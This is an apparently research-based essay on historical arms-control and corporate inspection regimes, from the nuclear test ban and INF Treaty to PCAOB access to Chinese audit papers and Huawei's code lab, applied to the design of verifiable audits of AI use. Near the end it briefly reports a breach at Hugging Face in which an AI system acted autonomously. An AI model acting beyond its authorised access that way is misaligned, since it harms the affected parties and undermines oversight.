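The April offer, described in a newspaper report of the time, Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, left the two sides little more than one inspection a year apart. But in July the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told the Western envoys that he would allow no inspections. The three governments then banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could monitor from outside, but not underground tests.

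A misunderstanding had made things worse. According to *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a history by the State Department's Office of the Historian, the Soviets came away from two informal talks believing that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, would settle for two to four inspections. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten, and no interpreter had been present. Khrushchev therefore thought he was accepting an American offer, which the United States then denied making.

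The difference between three and seven inspections mattered more than it might seem. William Foster, the head of the American disarmament agency, expected 40 or 50 unidentified tremors a year in the Soviet Union and thought intelligence could rule out perhaps half. John McCone, the director of the CIA, recorded this in a February 1963 note, published by the Office of the Historian as *260. Memorandum for the File*. If 25 suspicious events remain, inspectors pick among them at random, and they always recognise a test when they reach one, a single secret test has a 12% chance of discovery with three inspections and 28% with seven. The chance of discovering at least one of six tests, about the minimum McCone mentions for turning a new American device into a weapon, is 58% with three inspections and 90% with seven. Real inspectors should do better, because they would go to the most suspicious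 tremors first.

Khrushchev said that the inspectors would be spies, a reasonable fear given that American officials hoped inspections would help to open up Soviet society. He later wrote in his memoirs, which Burr and Montford quote, that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Kennedy admitted that he did not fully understand Khrushchev's difficulty, and offered to accept any reasonable precaution on the inspectors' journey as long as they could confirm that they had reached the right spot. Khrushchev may have thought that such precautions would do little to hide the weakness of the whole Soviet arsenal.

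The usual solution became to leave anything that needed an inspector out of the agreement. In 1972 the superpowers agreed to limit missile launchers and missile defences. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) notes that both agreements relied entirely on satellites and other intelligence for verification. The drawback was already clear from the test ban, after which underground testing became routine and weapons development continued. Governments could do the same with AI by agreeing to count large data centres but not to check what they are used for.

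### Who decides what is adequate

Daley calls both figures, three and seven, political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, which no seismologist could have made for the two governments. The argument comes from the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, whose *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* (2019) traces the word "adequate" to a group of American strategists around 1961. Until then Washington had wanted proof that inspections would work before it accepted any limits. The strategists proposed a looser standard, under which monitoring is adequate if it can deter or detect militarily significant violations in time to prevent harm to national security. Paul Nitze, who negotiated for the United States in the 1980s, defined "effective" verification in nearly the same way. Secretary of State James Baker later added that it should catch patterns of small violations, according to New Paradigms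 Forum's *FMCT Verification*.

Under all of these definitions, somebody still has to decide which violations are significant. The meeting between Foster and McCone shows how widely two officials could disagree while using the same estimates. Foster thought that the Soviets could probably get away with one test or a few, but not with a meaningful series, and considered six inspections a year acceptable. McCone did not dispute the numbers, but he worried that a treaty would halt American weapons work with no guarantee that Soviet work would also stop, and that France and China would not join. More inspections would have addressed only part of his objection.

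Gallagher goes further and argues that opponents of a treaty often hide political motives behind technical claims that nobody can disprove. One example from the test-ban debate is "decoupling", or setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the tremor. The effect is real, but Daley explains that its practical importance depended on guesses about geology, construction and the other traces a cheat would leave, and opponents could always choose the guesses most favourable to the cheat. Similar arguments returned when the superpowers renegotiated the checks on two smaller testing treaties between 1982 and 1990. Van Der Vink and Paine (1993) conclude in *The politics of verification* that those talks showed how people can misuse technical arguments for political ends, although the talks also produced new procedures and changed attitudes about Soviet compliance.

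Gallagher's *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990) finds that governments agree on verification when the key players at home and abroad want the treaty and believe that workable checks will not cost too much. The first condition is nearly circular, but the finding still suggests a useful test, which is to resolve a technical objection and see whether the objector changes position.

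Coe and Vaynman, unlike Gallagher, think domestic hawks have so much influence only because inspections leak secrets, which leads each government to refuse the access that would satisfy the other side's hawks. Both accounts fit the test ban. Coe and Vaynman's better explains Khrushchev's refusal, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a full ban because they wanted to keep testing even if a ban could be verified, which fits Gallagher's account better.

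A detection rate therefore won't settle the argument over a verifiable audit. A legislator who wants the audit may think a 95% chance of catching widespread abuse is generous, while an opponent will ask about the remaining 5%. The parties would do better to agree, before anyone knows whom the answer will favour, on how large a violation they need to catch. Daley recommends joint technical trials before positions harden, and cites a group of scientists who tested methods for a later test-ban treaty. Their testing took two decades, and AI negotiators would need to work much faster.

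### The missile treaty and the American retreat

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 put Gallagher's test into practice, because Moscow suddenly met the main American objection.

The dispute began with the SS-20, an accurate, truck-mounted Soviet missile with three warheads. From 1977 the Soviet Union deployed it within range of Western Europe and Asia. NATO answered in 1979 with a plan to station American missiles in Europe while offering talks. In 1981 President Reagan proposed that both sides give up all such missiles, partly at the urging of Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, though few people in Washington had reason to expect the Soviet Union to accept. In *No Losers*, Perkovich cites the proposal as a case of a hawkish government pursuing arms control so that Congress would pay for new weapons.

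Satellites could count missiles in fixed silos but could easily lose track of a launcher that moved at night. American negotiators therefore demanded "anytime, anywhere" inspections, with nearly free access to any site connected with missiles. The Soviets refused because they expected the inspectors to study weapons that the treaty did not cover. They walked out of the talks in November 1983, when the first American missiles arrived in Europe, and returned in 1985.

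The reversal came under Mikhail Gorbachev. In February 1987 the Soviet leadership stopped insisting that missile defence and long-range weapons be settled in the same deal. In documents published by the National Security Archive (2019), Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev argued that the Soviet Union needed a major initiative to get any agreement before Reagan left office. In April, Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz a verification system that went beyond what the Americans were prepared to accept.

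Time reported that summer that the FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies opposed the American proposal because they feared the Soviets might agree to it, which would also let Soviet inspectors into American factories. A Pentagon official said the thought of Soviet inspectors in a Martin Marietta missile plant "drove our people up the wall". After Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze proposed extremely strict inspections of missile sites, factories and chemical-weapons installations, American negotiators cut surprise inspections back to a few facilities.

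Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator, told ADST, an archive of diplomats' oral histories, that officials would think of a way to cheat, devise an inspection to stop it, and then think of another way to cheat. A White House colleague called this the "Fruit Loops problem", because the American draft would have let the Soviets demand to search a breakfast-cereal factory.

Conservatives were furious. Orrin Hatch, a Republican senator and normally a White House ally, predicted an outcry for stronger measures. The administration replied that surprise inspections had become unnecessary once both sides agreed to scrap every missile of this kind, since no factories or launch sites would remain. This was only partly convincing, because a total ban makes evidence easier to interpret, since a single missile proves cheating, but doesn't help anyone find a missile in an undeclared warehouse.

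Glitman suspected that the Soviets were also bluffing, and that they took positions more open than they would have honoured to score propaganda points. The National Security Archive reads the Soviet documents as evidence that they were really willing. Washington chose not to find out by accepting the Soviet positions.

### What the inspectors got to see

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December 1987, and inspections began the following July. American teams could visit 130 Soviet sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia within 60 days. Soviet teams could visit 31 American sites in the United States and Western Europe. Each team had ten members, and the host's escorts stayed with them throughout. The two countries could carry out more than 340 inspections between them in the first full year. For comparison, Harahan counts five inspections in 1987 under the Stockholm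 Document, an agreement among 35 states that let small teams of officers watch large military exercises.

Inspectors checked the initial lists of missiles, watched crews destroy them, confirmed that bases had closed, and could return at short notice. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. American planners expected to need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year for the inspections.

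The factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, needed a different arrangement because it had assembled the banned SS-20 and also assembled the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The missiles' first stages looked alike from outside, and both missiles left the factory in closed canisters. The United States therefore stationed up to 30 inspectors at the factory gates to keep watch around the clock and patrol the perimeter. They could measure what came out and open a canister a few times a year. Glitman recalls that sampling specialists thought this many openings gave a fairly good chance of catching an SS-20. The negotiators also wrote into the treaty a machine for looking through the canister wall, though engineers had not yet built one.

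Soviet inspectors got the same right at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile. The United States had no similar pair of missiles that inspectors could confuse, so the arrangement probably mattered more for equality than for detection. Equality mattered so much to the negotiators that, near the end of the talks, they nearly came to blows over whether American inspectors could open as small a container as Soviet inspectors could.

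The gate at Votkinsk is the closest thing in this history to a verifiable audit. Inspectors stood at the one place every missile had to pass, and the planned sensor was meant to show whether a missile was of the banned type without revealing how the permitted type worked. Where the treaty gave inspectors no access, the Soviets had to make satellite monitoring easier instead. The White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message from the President of the United States* (1988) explains that they had to open the roofs of SS-25 garages on short notice, up to six times a year.

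### Why Moscow agreed in 1987 and not in 1983

The talks of 1980–83 and those of 1985–87 make a good comparison because the two states, the missiles and the difficulty of tracking mobile launchers were the same. Coe and Vaynman attribute the different outcome to inspections that would reveal less of military value. They write that from 1986 American officials worked on more limited inspections, with access to one production plant and the Votkinsk sensor, although the Soviets could still have hidden some violations. Soviet leaders also came to think that their generals resisted inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence, so inspectors might embarrass the army but would hardly affect the balance of power.

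The timing complicates this explanation. Coe and Vaynman place the "anytime, anywhere" demand in the earlier talks, but the National Security Archive dates the "any time and place" proposal to March 1987, and Time reported the retreat from surprise inspections only that summer. By then Gorbachev had offered more access than Washington wanted. If his offer was sincere, the narrower inspections were needed to keep American consent and did little to win Soviet consent.

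Other things had changed too. The United States now had missiles in Europe with very short flight times to Soviet targets, so if Moscow refused, it would still face a threat that had only been planned in 1980. A ban on all the missiles was also easier to check than a limit on their number. One success isn't enough to determine how much each change contributed. Still, the leak seems less fixed by the technology than the bargaining model assumes. It depends partly on what leaders believe, and the people who run secret facilities have strong reasons to exaggerate it to them. A negotiator who wants a government to accept audits of its AI use should therefore try to give its political leaders an independent estimate of the harm an audit would do.

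### When the inspected state cannot separate its secrets

Inspectors in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War faced the opposite situation. To verify that Saddam Hussein had ended his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, the UN needed access to presidential palaces large enough to hide them. It also needed access to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing the programmes and guarding Saddam's life. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had placed its own people in earlier inspection teams.

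Almost every visit Iraq obstructed was to one of these sites. Washington took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed visits mostly out of fear for the regime's survival, and that full inspections could have prevented the 2003 war if they had not put Saddam in danger. The American suspicion had some basis, because Iraq had concealed most of its biological programme for years, until Saddam's son-in-law defected. Still, the case shows that a refusal is weak evidence of a violation when the inspecting party could also use the access for other purposes.

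The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but provides for no routine inspections. Diplomats spent years drafting a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to laboratories and factories. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would put American biodefence work and company secrets at risk without reliably catching cheats. Daley notes that export controls were also in dispute.

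This time nobody found an equivalent of the factory gate. Missiles are large and have to leave the plant, but a few flasks of a dangerous germ can stay inside, so an inspector would have to look at the production process itself, which is often what a company most wants to hide. Drug companies also had less to gain than missile contractors. A missile contractor works for the government that signs the treaty and can bill it for the trouble, while a drug company would have carried the risk for a benefit that went to everyone.

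In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. Eleven months later, Daley wrote that the convention still had no standing international verification regime. AI might help to analyse what inspectors collect, but states would still have to agree on what inspectors may collect, and the earlier talks broke down over that question.

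### How acceptance ended

The INF Treaty remained in force for 31 years, but its inspections ended after 13. Glitman explains that experts expected the banned missiles to be obsolete by then, so any hidden ones would have lost most of their value. This reasoning did not account for new missiles. According to Perkovich, Russia later deployed one that broke the treaty, and by then American inspectors had lost their right to inspect. Russia made accusations of its own. The treaty's commission for such disputes could not resolve either side's accusations, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019 after the United States withdrew. Mayhew and colleagues conclude that governments should raise suspicions early and in private, because positions harden once an accusation is public.

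An AI audit could repeat this mistake if its designers base its end date on the useful life of today's chips or models. The right to inspect would then lapse just as new systems arrive.

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited long-range nuclear weapons and allowed short-notice inspections of bases. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's inspections and data exchanges. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Mayhew and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that nothing had replaced it, and that many nuclear-armed states were modernising their arsenals, raising their stated ceilings and developing new kinds of weapon.

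The United States has usually left agreements openly, while Russia has tended to cheat. Perkovich notes that the other side was complying when the United States withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences and from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. An audited party therefore has to consider what happens if it complies and its partner leaves anyway. It can close its sites again, but it can't take back what inspectors have already learned.

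### What the successful cases have in common

| Case | Access the checking side wanted | Response | How long access lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1958–63 | 20 inspections a year, later 7 | Moscow offered 3 at most, then none | Never began |
| INF talks, 1980–83 | Nearly any missile site | Moscow refused | Never began |
| INF talks, 1985–87 | The same, later only listed sites | Moscow agreed and Washington narrowed its demand | 13 years |
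| Iraq after 1991 | Any suspect site, including palaces | Iraq obstructed the most sensitive visits | Partial and interrupted |
| Biological weapons protocol | Declarations and visits | Washington rejected the draft in 2001 | Never began |
| New START | Short-notice visits to bases | Both sides agreed in 2010 | About 9 years |

In both of the lasting cases, the two governments could write down beforehand what inspectors would look for and where. The initial INF lists contained 161 sites. But a secret nuclear test could happen under almost any hill, and a biological weapon could come from almost any modern laboratory, so inspectors looking for either would have needed an open-ended right to search.

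Both lasting cases were also reciprocal. Each side had to accept the same inspections it demanded of the other, so it dropped the demands it could not accept itself. This made the inspections weaker but acceptable. Iraq could not demand inspections in return. A company cannot inspect its regulator either, so something else has to limit the regulator's demands, such as a court or a fixed list of permitted questions.

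The officials who guarded state secrets rarely volunteered to let inspectors in. Gorbachev overruled them, while American presidents more often won their support with concessions. Perkovich observes that military leaders usually want money for other weapons in return for endorsing a treaty. The Joint Chiefs accepted the 1963 test ban once the White House met their conditions on further testing and better monitoring. Such concessions can defeat the purpose of an agreement, but a negotiator who has nothing to offer the security services should expect them to find technical faults in any verifier.

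Experience with small inspections also helped. The Stockholm Document came first and gave hosts no right to refuse inspections. The INF Treaty followed within two years, and American officials treated it as a trial for the larger START I treaty of 1991, whose inspection rules ran to 74 pages. None of the rejected schemes followed a smaller working version that could have shown officials what inspectors would learn.

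Rival states have accepted inspections even when relations were hostile. Reagan's negotiators eased their demands in the same week that he accused Moscow of massacring civilians in Afghanistan. American and Russian inspectors kept visiting each other's nuclear bases for years after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

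## When firms and states opened their records to keep market access

American and Soviet leaders accepted inspectors partly because each side got the same access in return. A government that controls a valuable market can instead make inspection a condition of entry. In the bargaining model, this makes refusal worse for the audited party, even if the inspection is just as intrusive. China accepted such a condition in 2022, when it let American inspectors read the files of its companies' auditors. The Chinese telecoms company Huawei opened its source code to a laboratory under British supervision in 2010, but Britain later ordered Huawei's equipment out of 5G networks anyway.

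### The dispute over Chinese audit papers

A company that sells shares on an American exchange must have an accounting firm audit its accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron fraud, inspects those firms. Its inspectors read a firm's work papers, meaning the client documents, calculations and notes behind an audit, to judge whether the firm checked enough before it signed the audit report.

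The PCAOB works in more than 50 jurisdictions, but Chinese authorities obstructed it for over a decade. They cited national security, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Audit Watchdog Created After Enron Might Be Dismantled*, and argued that work papers might contain state secrets. The concern was plausible, because the auditor of a state oil company sees contracts and dealings with ministries that are unrelated to the quality of the audit. The two sides signed a memorandum in 2013 and then, according to Jones Day's *US and Chinese regulators sign agreement on access to audit materials* (2022), spent years negotiating over access.

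In 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which added a penalty for blocking inspections. Under the act, the PCAOB decides whether a foreign government lets it inspect auditors completely. If it decides three times in a row that the government does not, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, must ban trading in the shares of companies that used the auditors it couldn't inspect. The PCAOB first decided this about China in 2021, which put hundreds of companies at risk, and the first bans could have come in 2024.

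Beijing signed an agreement with the PCAOB on 26 August 2022. According to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022), the PCAOB chooses which firms, audits and suspected violations to examine, without consulting Chinese officials. Its inspectors see complete work papers, keep what they need, and can question anyone who worked on the audits. China's securities regulator stressed in its own announcement that the Americans would get the papers through Chinese regulators and that Chinese officials would take part in the interviews. Both descriptions can be true. The arrangement let Beijing see everything the Americans took, which probably made the agreement easier for Beijing to accept.

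Two weeks before the signing, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They blamed low trading volumes and the cost of a listing. Whatever the reason, their departure put some of China's most sensitive audit work papers beyond the PCAOB's future reach.

### What the inspectors found in Hong Kong

More than 30 PCAOB staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits by KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. They used the visit to test the agreement as well as the auditors. A second PCAOB *FACT SHEET* (2022), from December, explains that they deliberately picked audits of the kind that Chinese authorities had withheld before, such as those of large state-owned companies. They started with five and added three during the inspections, one of them because of something a firm disclosed on the first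 day of fieldwork. They also requested documents in two batches, due at the midpoint and at the end, to see whether the authorities would meet both deadlines.

The authorities met the PCAOB's tests, redacted nothing and produced every witness it had listed. An audit of AI use could easily copy these tests. The auditor could begin with records that the audited party used to withhold, then change its request halfway through. A party that has prepared a clean set of records for show will find the second request harder to satisfy.

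The PCAOB published the results in May 2023. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG audits and three of the four PwC audits. Such a deficiency means that the firm did not gather enough evidence to support its opinion. It does not show that the company's accounts were false. The audits mostly covered financial years ending in 2021 (CNN, 2023), so the firms began the work before anyone had agreed to let inspectors see it. Erica Williams, who chaired the PCAOB, said high deficiency rates were not unexpected in a place that inspectors were visiting for the first time. The PCAOB also looks for risky audits to inspect, so the rate of seven in eight is not representative of Chinese audits in general.

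None of this endangered the listings of the roughly 170 mainland companies on American exchanges, according to the South China Morning Post's *US accounting regulator finds ‘unacceptable rate’ of shortcomings in mainland China audits*. The PCAOB had withdrawn its negative decision in December 2022, before it published any findings, because the law penalises a refusal of access and leaves bad audits to ordinary disciplinary action. A firm gets a year to correct quality-control weaknesses before the PCAOB makes them public. In November 2023, the PCAOB fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million.

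Beijing probably found inspections much easier to accept because the listings depended on access to the papers, not on what was in them. An AI regulator could likewise suspend an operator at once for refusing an audit but allow time to correct careless violations that the audit finds. This approach suits sloppy record-keeping better than deliberate abuse, since a ministry that has been reading its opponents' messages should not get a year to stop.

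In her December 2022 statement for the PCAOB, Williams attributed Beijing's change of position solely to the leverage Congress created by threatening delisting. Her agency had an interest in that account, but the chronology supports it. The 2013 memorandum did not threaten delisting, and it did not give access to the papers. Chinese regulators began handing over documents for American investigations in April 2022, a few months after the first negative decision and before any agreement. But China's economy was weak that year, which may have made foreign capital more valuable to Beijing, so the law may not have been the only cause.

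### Access in 2026

Inspections have continued. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that about a dozen companies, including the ride-hailing company Didi, came up for review in 2023. The PCAOB (2026) released a report dated January 2026 on KPMG's Hong Kong firm. Congress had meanwhile strengthened the threat by cutting the waiting period from three years to two.

American officials are now less sure what the access is worth. In February 2026, SEC chair Paul Atkins told a Senate committee that new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, 2026, *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). In October, the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China, where he watched inspections in Shanghai and met senior regulators. It was the first such visit by a head of the agency, according to *US top auditor visits China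 for inspections* (China Economic Review, 2026).

The agreement is also at risk from the American side. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to close the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC. PCAOB chair Williams warned, in Accounting Today's *PCAOB chair fights proposal to shut down audit regulator*, that the agreement with China would not transfer and that a new one could take years. A Senate procedural ruling stopped the plan, but the agency has since lost staff and money. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026) suggests that its inspectors may be under pressure to overlook problems at the largest firms. The inspections could therefore become less useful even if China keeps its side of the agreement. An AI agreement should protect the inspecting body's budget and name a successor in case that body is closed.

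Opening auditors' files may also stop being enough to keep a listing. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar* (2026) describes a July 2026 letter in which two Republican lawmakers, John Moolenaar and Rick Scott, asked the SEC to restrict companies that the Defense Department classes as Chinese military companies. That list had just grown by 65 names. If the SEC agrees, some companies could lose the American market even if their auditors' files are open, and Beijing would have less reason to keep the files open.

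### Huawei's laboratory in Banbury

Huawei makes equipment for phone networks, and British officials worried that the Chinese state could exploit flaws or hidden access in it. In response, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010, under arrangements with the government. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018) describes these arrangements. The centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, and Huawei paid the staff, who held British security clearances and examined source code that the company showed to very few outsiders.

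A parliamentary committee objected in 2013 that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government responded with an oversight board that included Huawei and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, came to lead. The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited whether the laboratory could work independently of Huawei's headquarters, and Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report* notes that the audit for the 2020 report found no major concern. The laboratory's own work is better evidence of its independence, because its staff spent years documenting their employer's bad engineering. Some AI companies now host resident evaluators, which raises the same question of who pays and supervises them.

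The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 1st Annual Report*, which covers 2014–15, advised that the arrangement had sufficiently reduced the risks to national security. In 2018 the board could no longer give that assurance, and a year later it reported "no material progress" on the faults it had raised, according to Telecoms Tech News (2019). Skadden's *UK government issues report on Huawei* (2019) quotes the board's finding of "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering, which the board did not attribute to interference by the Chinese state. The absence of that attribution was only partly reassuring, because attackers from any country can exploit accidental flaws, and deliberate flaws are hard to tell from accidental ones in badly organised code.

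### Matching the code to the product

The laboratory's more basic difficulty was matching the source code it read to the software in use. A compiler turns the source code that programmers write into a binary, the file that a machine runs. The engineers in Banbury read source code, while British phone companies installed binaries that Huawei had built elsewhere. To check that the two matched, the engineers had to build a binary from the source code they held and compare its fingerprint with that of the installed one.

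The comparison works only if the same source code always produces exactly the same file. Many build processes don't do this, because they insert the date into the file or give different results with different compiler versions. Computing's *Government report warns of security risks posed by Huawei hardware* quotes the board as saying that Huawei could not "repeatably build a product to a consistent binary". A mismatch could therefore come from a hidden change or just from the build process. Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* reported that the board also found Huawei had too little control over software from other suppliers, some of which was about to lose long-term support.

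Huawei committed to matching binaries for all the carrier products it sold in Britain from December 2020, according to Capacity Media's *Try harder, disappointed UK cyber security report tells Huawei*. That was ten years after the laboratory opened and five months after Britain decided to remove the equipment.

An AI audit can fail in the same way. Both sides read and approve the verifier's source code, but the chip's attestation contains the fingerprint of a binary. Unless the build is repeatable, nobody can confirm that the binary came from the approved source. An AI model's weights need no compiler, so their fingerprint is simpler to check. However, operators often convert a model to a more compact format before running it, and that step must be repeatable too. Repeatability is routine engineering if the designers require it from the start, but Huawei's experience suggests that adding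 it to a large body of old code is slow and expensive.

### Why Britain excluded Huawei anyway

In January 2020 the British government decided to keep Huawei out of the core of Britain's 5G networks but let it supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts. In May the United States barred chip makers around the world from using American technology to make chips that Huawei had designed. Huawei would have to rebuild its products around other components, and the NCSC concluded that it could no longer count on being able to assess them. On 14 July ministers banned phone companies from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and gave them until the end of 2027 to remove what they had.

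The oversight board's next report, finished in September, still found slow progress on repairs but considered the risks manageable, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no ‘significant improvement’ in Huawei’s overall security practices*. Nothing Huawei showed in Banbury could have changed the American sanctions. Politics mattered too, because Washington had lobbied for a ban and dozens of the government's own MPs had rebelled over Huawei in March. The sanctions may have given ministers a technical reason for a decision they were already finding hard to avoid.

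Huawei benefited from cooperating, since the laboratory had helped it stay in British networks for a decade. But the board could only advise, and nobody had promised Huawei that a good report would keep it there.

### Market access as a lever for AI audits

Delisting was a credible threat because it would follow from the PCAOB's decisions unless somebody stopped it. Congress had already voted, so no official had to choose the moment or take the blame. A search system whose legal authority lapses unless the verifier returns a valid result has the same design. Britain's threat to ban Huawei was discretionary and expensive to carry out. Oliver Dowden, the responsible minister, told Parliament that the ban and earlier restrictions would delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. Huawei could reasonably doubt for years that Britain would impose the ban, which may be one reason the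 repairs went so slowly.

A regulator that shut out a leading AI developer would likewise hurt its own hospitals, companies and programmers. The threat of exclusion is more believable when a rival's model is nearly as good, or when the exclusion covers only public contracts. The market must also be large enough that the developer wants to keep it. The United States could threaten delisting because Chinese companies valued American investors, but a small country that made the same demand of an AI developer might lose the service.

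The two cases differ in who could consent to an inspection. Huawei owned its source code and could decide to show it. KPMG Huazhen held the work papers, but Beijing decided whether foreigners could read them, so Congress had to threaten the firm's clients to sway the Chinese government. Logs of AI use look more like the work papers. A developer or cloud company may hold them, but they contain its customers' secrets, and if a customer is an intelligence agency, the company can't agree to an audit on its own. Threatening the company then works only if the agency's government cares about the company's sales.

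Neither inspection examined exactly what the checking party was worried about. The PCAOB checks auditors, although investors want to know whether the companies are honest. The Banbury laboratory examined existing code, but much of the British debate was about what Beijing might order Huawei to do later. A verifiable audit would come closer to the actual concern because it tests records of how the AI is used. But a condition of sale most naturally covers what a company sells. Unless the condition also names internal use, a developer could open the logs of its commercial service to keep its market access and still decline to log what its own executives ask the model to do.

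A developer negotiating over an audit should want terms like Beijing's rather than Huawei's. Access to the audit papers had a defined reward, because the PCAOB's positive decision lifted the threat of delisting. Similarly, an AI licence could run for a fixed term after a valid audit, and the law could list the grounds for ending it early. Governments will insist on including national security, and Huawei's case shows how broadly that exception can apply. Even so, an audit would be worth more to the developer than Huawei's was if the government had to give reasons and pay compensation for ending the licence early.

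The comparison fails when the audited party is the state that controls the market. Beijing gave in over the audit papers because its companies wanted market access that Washington controlled, but no regulator can expel the American or Chinese government from its own territory. A supplier could refuse to sell AI to a ministry that rejects audits, but the ministry could turn to another supplier, build its own system or use the law to compel the first one. Countries that import their chips and models are more exposed, because exporters could make audits a condition of supply. The exporting countries would face no such condition unless they depended on one another for parts they couldn't replace.

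Beijing also gave up little. It let foreigners read the files behind company accounts, after five of its biggest state companies had decided to leave the foreign stock exchange. A government that uses AI to watch its opponents would risk its hold on power by letting outsiders audit it, and it doesn't need access to a foreign stock exchange to keep watching them.

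## What frontier developers have accepted, and why

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have all let outsiders test their internal models, and since October 2026 Anthropic has given some of those outsiders desks in its offices. Google has also run tests in sealed hardware that hid its model from the testers and the testers' questions from Google. These were all checks of what the models can do or how dangerous they might be, not audits of how the models are used.

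### What a developer can gain

A customer who sends a question to an AI service can't tell which model answered it. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that a provider could pass the question to a cheaper model and the reply would still look competent. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple compare this with the used-car market before odometers, when buyers held back because sellers couldn't prove how far a car had travelled. Some companies have already adopted a form of verification. In Google's Private AI Compute service, for example, machines get the credentials they need only after they pass attestation, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*.

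Developers also worry about their own staff. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a workshop on AI verification, notes that proving which model is running would help a developer detect tampering by insiders. This may be the most dependable motive, since the company benefits even if nobody outside asks for a proof. Anthropic promised a prototype and released FlashProve in November 2026. Both motives give developers reason to fund tools that show which model gave an answer, whereas an audit of use has to establish who gave the instruction. Still, an auditor could use the same tools.

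A developer that makes safety claims has a different problem, because the evidence is often secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish details of its computing power or training. Its solution is to show them to evaluators who then publish their conclusions. Google's motive is narrower. It wants to show that its models didn't see the test questions during training, because a good score means little if they did.

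The fourth motive is assurance about rivals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for developers to slow down, but a company that slows down alone falls behind. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) lists checking compliance with "AI pacing requirements" among the possible uses of FlashProve. FlashProve alone would provide little assurance, because proving which model answered a customer doesn't show that a rival has stopped training a stronger one elsewhere.

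Developers may also accept checks to prevent stricter laws. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the companies' September accord with President Trump a stopgap for federal legislation. But Trump opposes such legislation and Congress is deadlocked, so the threat was fairly weak. This motive also doesn't explain Anthropic's behaviour very well, since Amodei has asked Congress for binding rules.

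### What a developer can lose

The best evidence that trade secrets matter comes from an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk.

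Customers' privacy is harder to reconcile with an audit of how a system is used. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google has long protected outside testers with "zero-logging protocols" and contracts. A company that promises not to keep a customer's questions can't keep the records an auditor would need. It could keep only the fingerprints and leave the readable records with the customer, but then the audit would work only if the customer cooperated. This is a serious weakness if the customer might be abusing the system.

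Outside checks can also take time. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) notes that earlier studies of companies' systems typically required lengthy legal agreements, a secure room or tight limits on the questions researchers could ask. Delays put a developer at a disadvantage when rivals release new models every few months. An audit of use shouldn't delay a release, because it examines a system that is already running, though somebody has to build the logging first.

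Legal exposure is probably a stronger reason to object to an audit of use than to a test. Duball reports that Anthropic's investor prospectus warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and that OpenAI faces a class action over a breach of the AI company Hugging Face in which an AI system acted autonomously. The New York Times had also obtained emails suggesting that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the breach. A log with cryptographic fingerprints would be harder to dispute than leaked emails. It would also protect a company that had done nothing wrong, but lawyers tend to worry more about the evidence it would provide against a company at fault.

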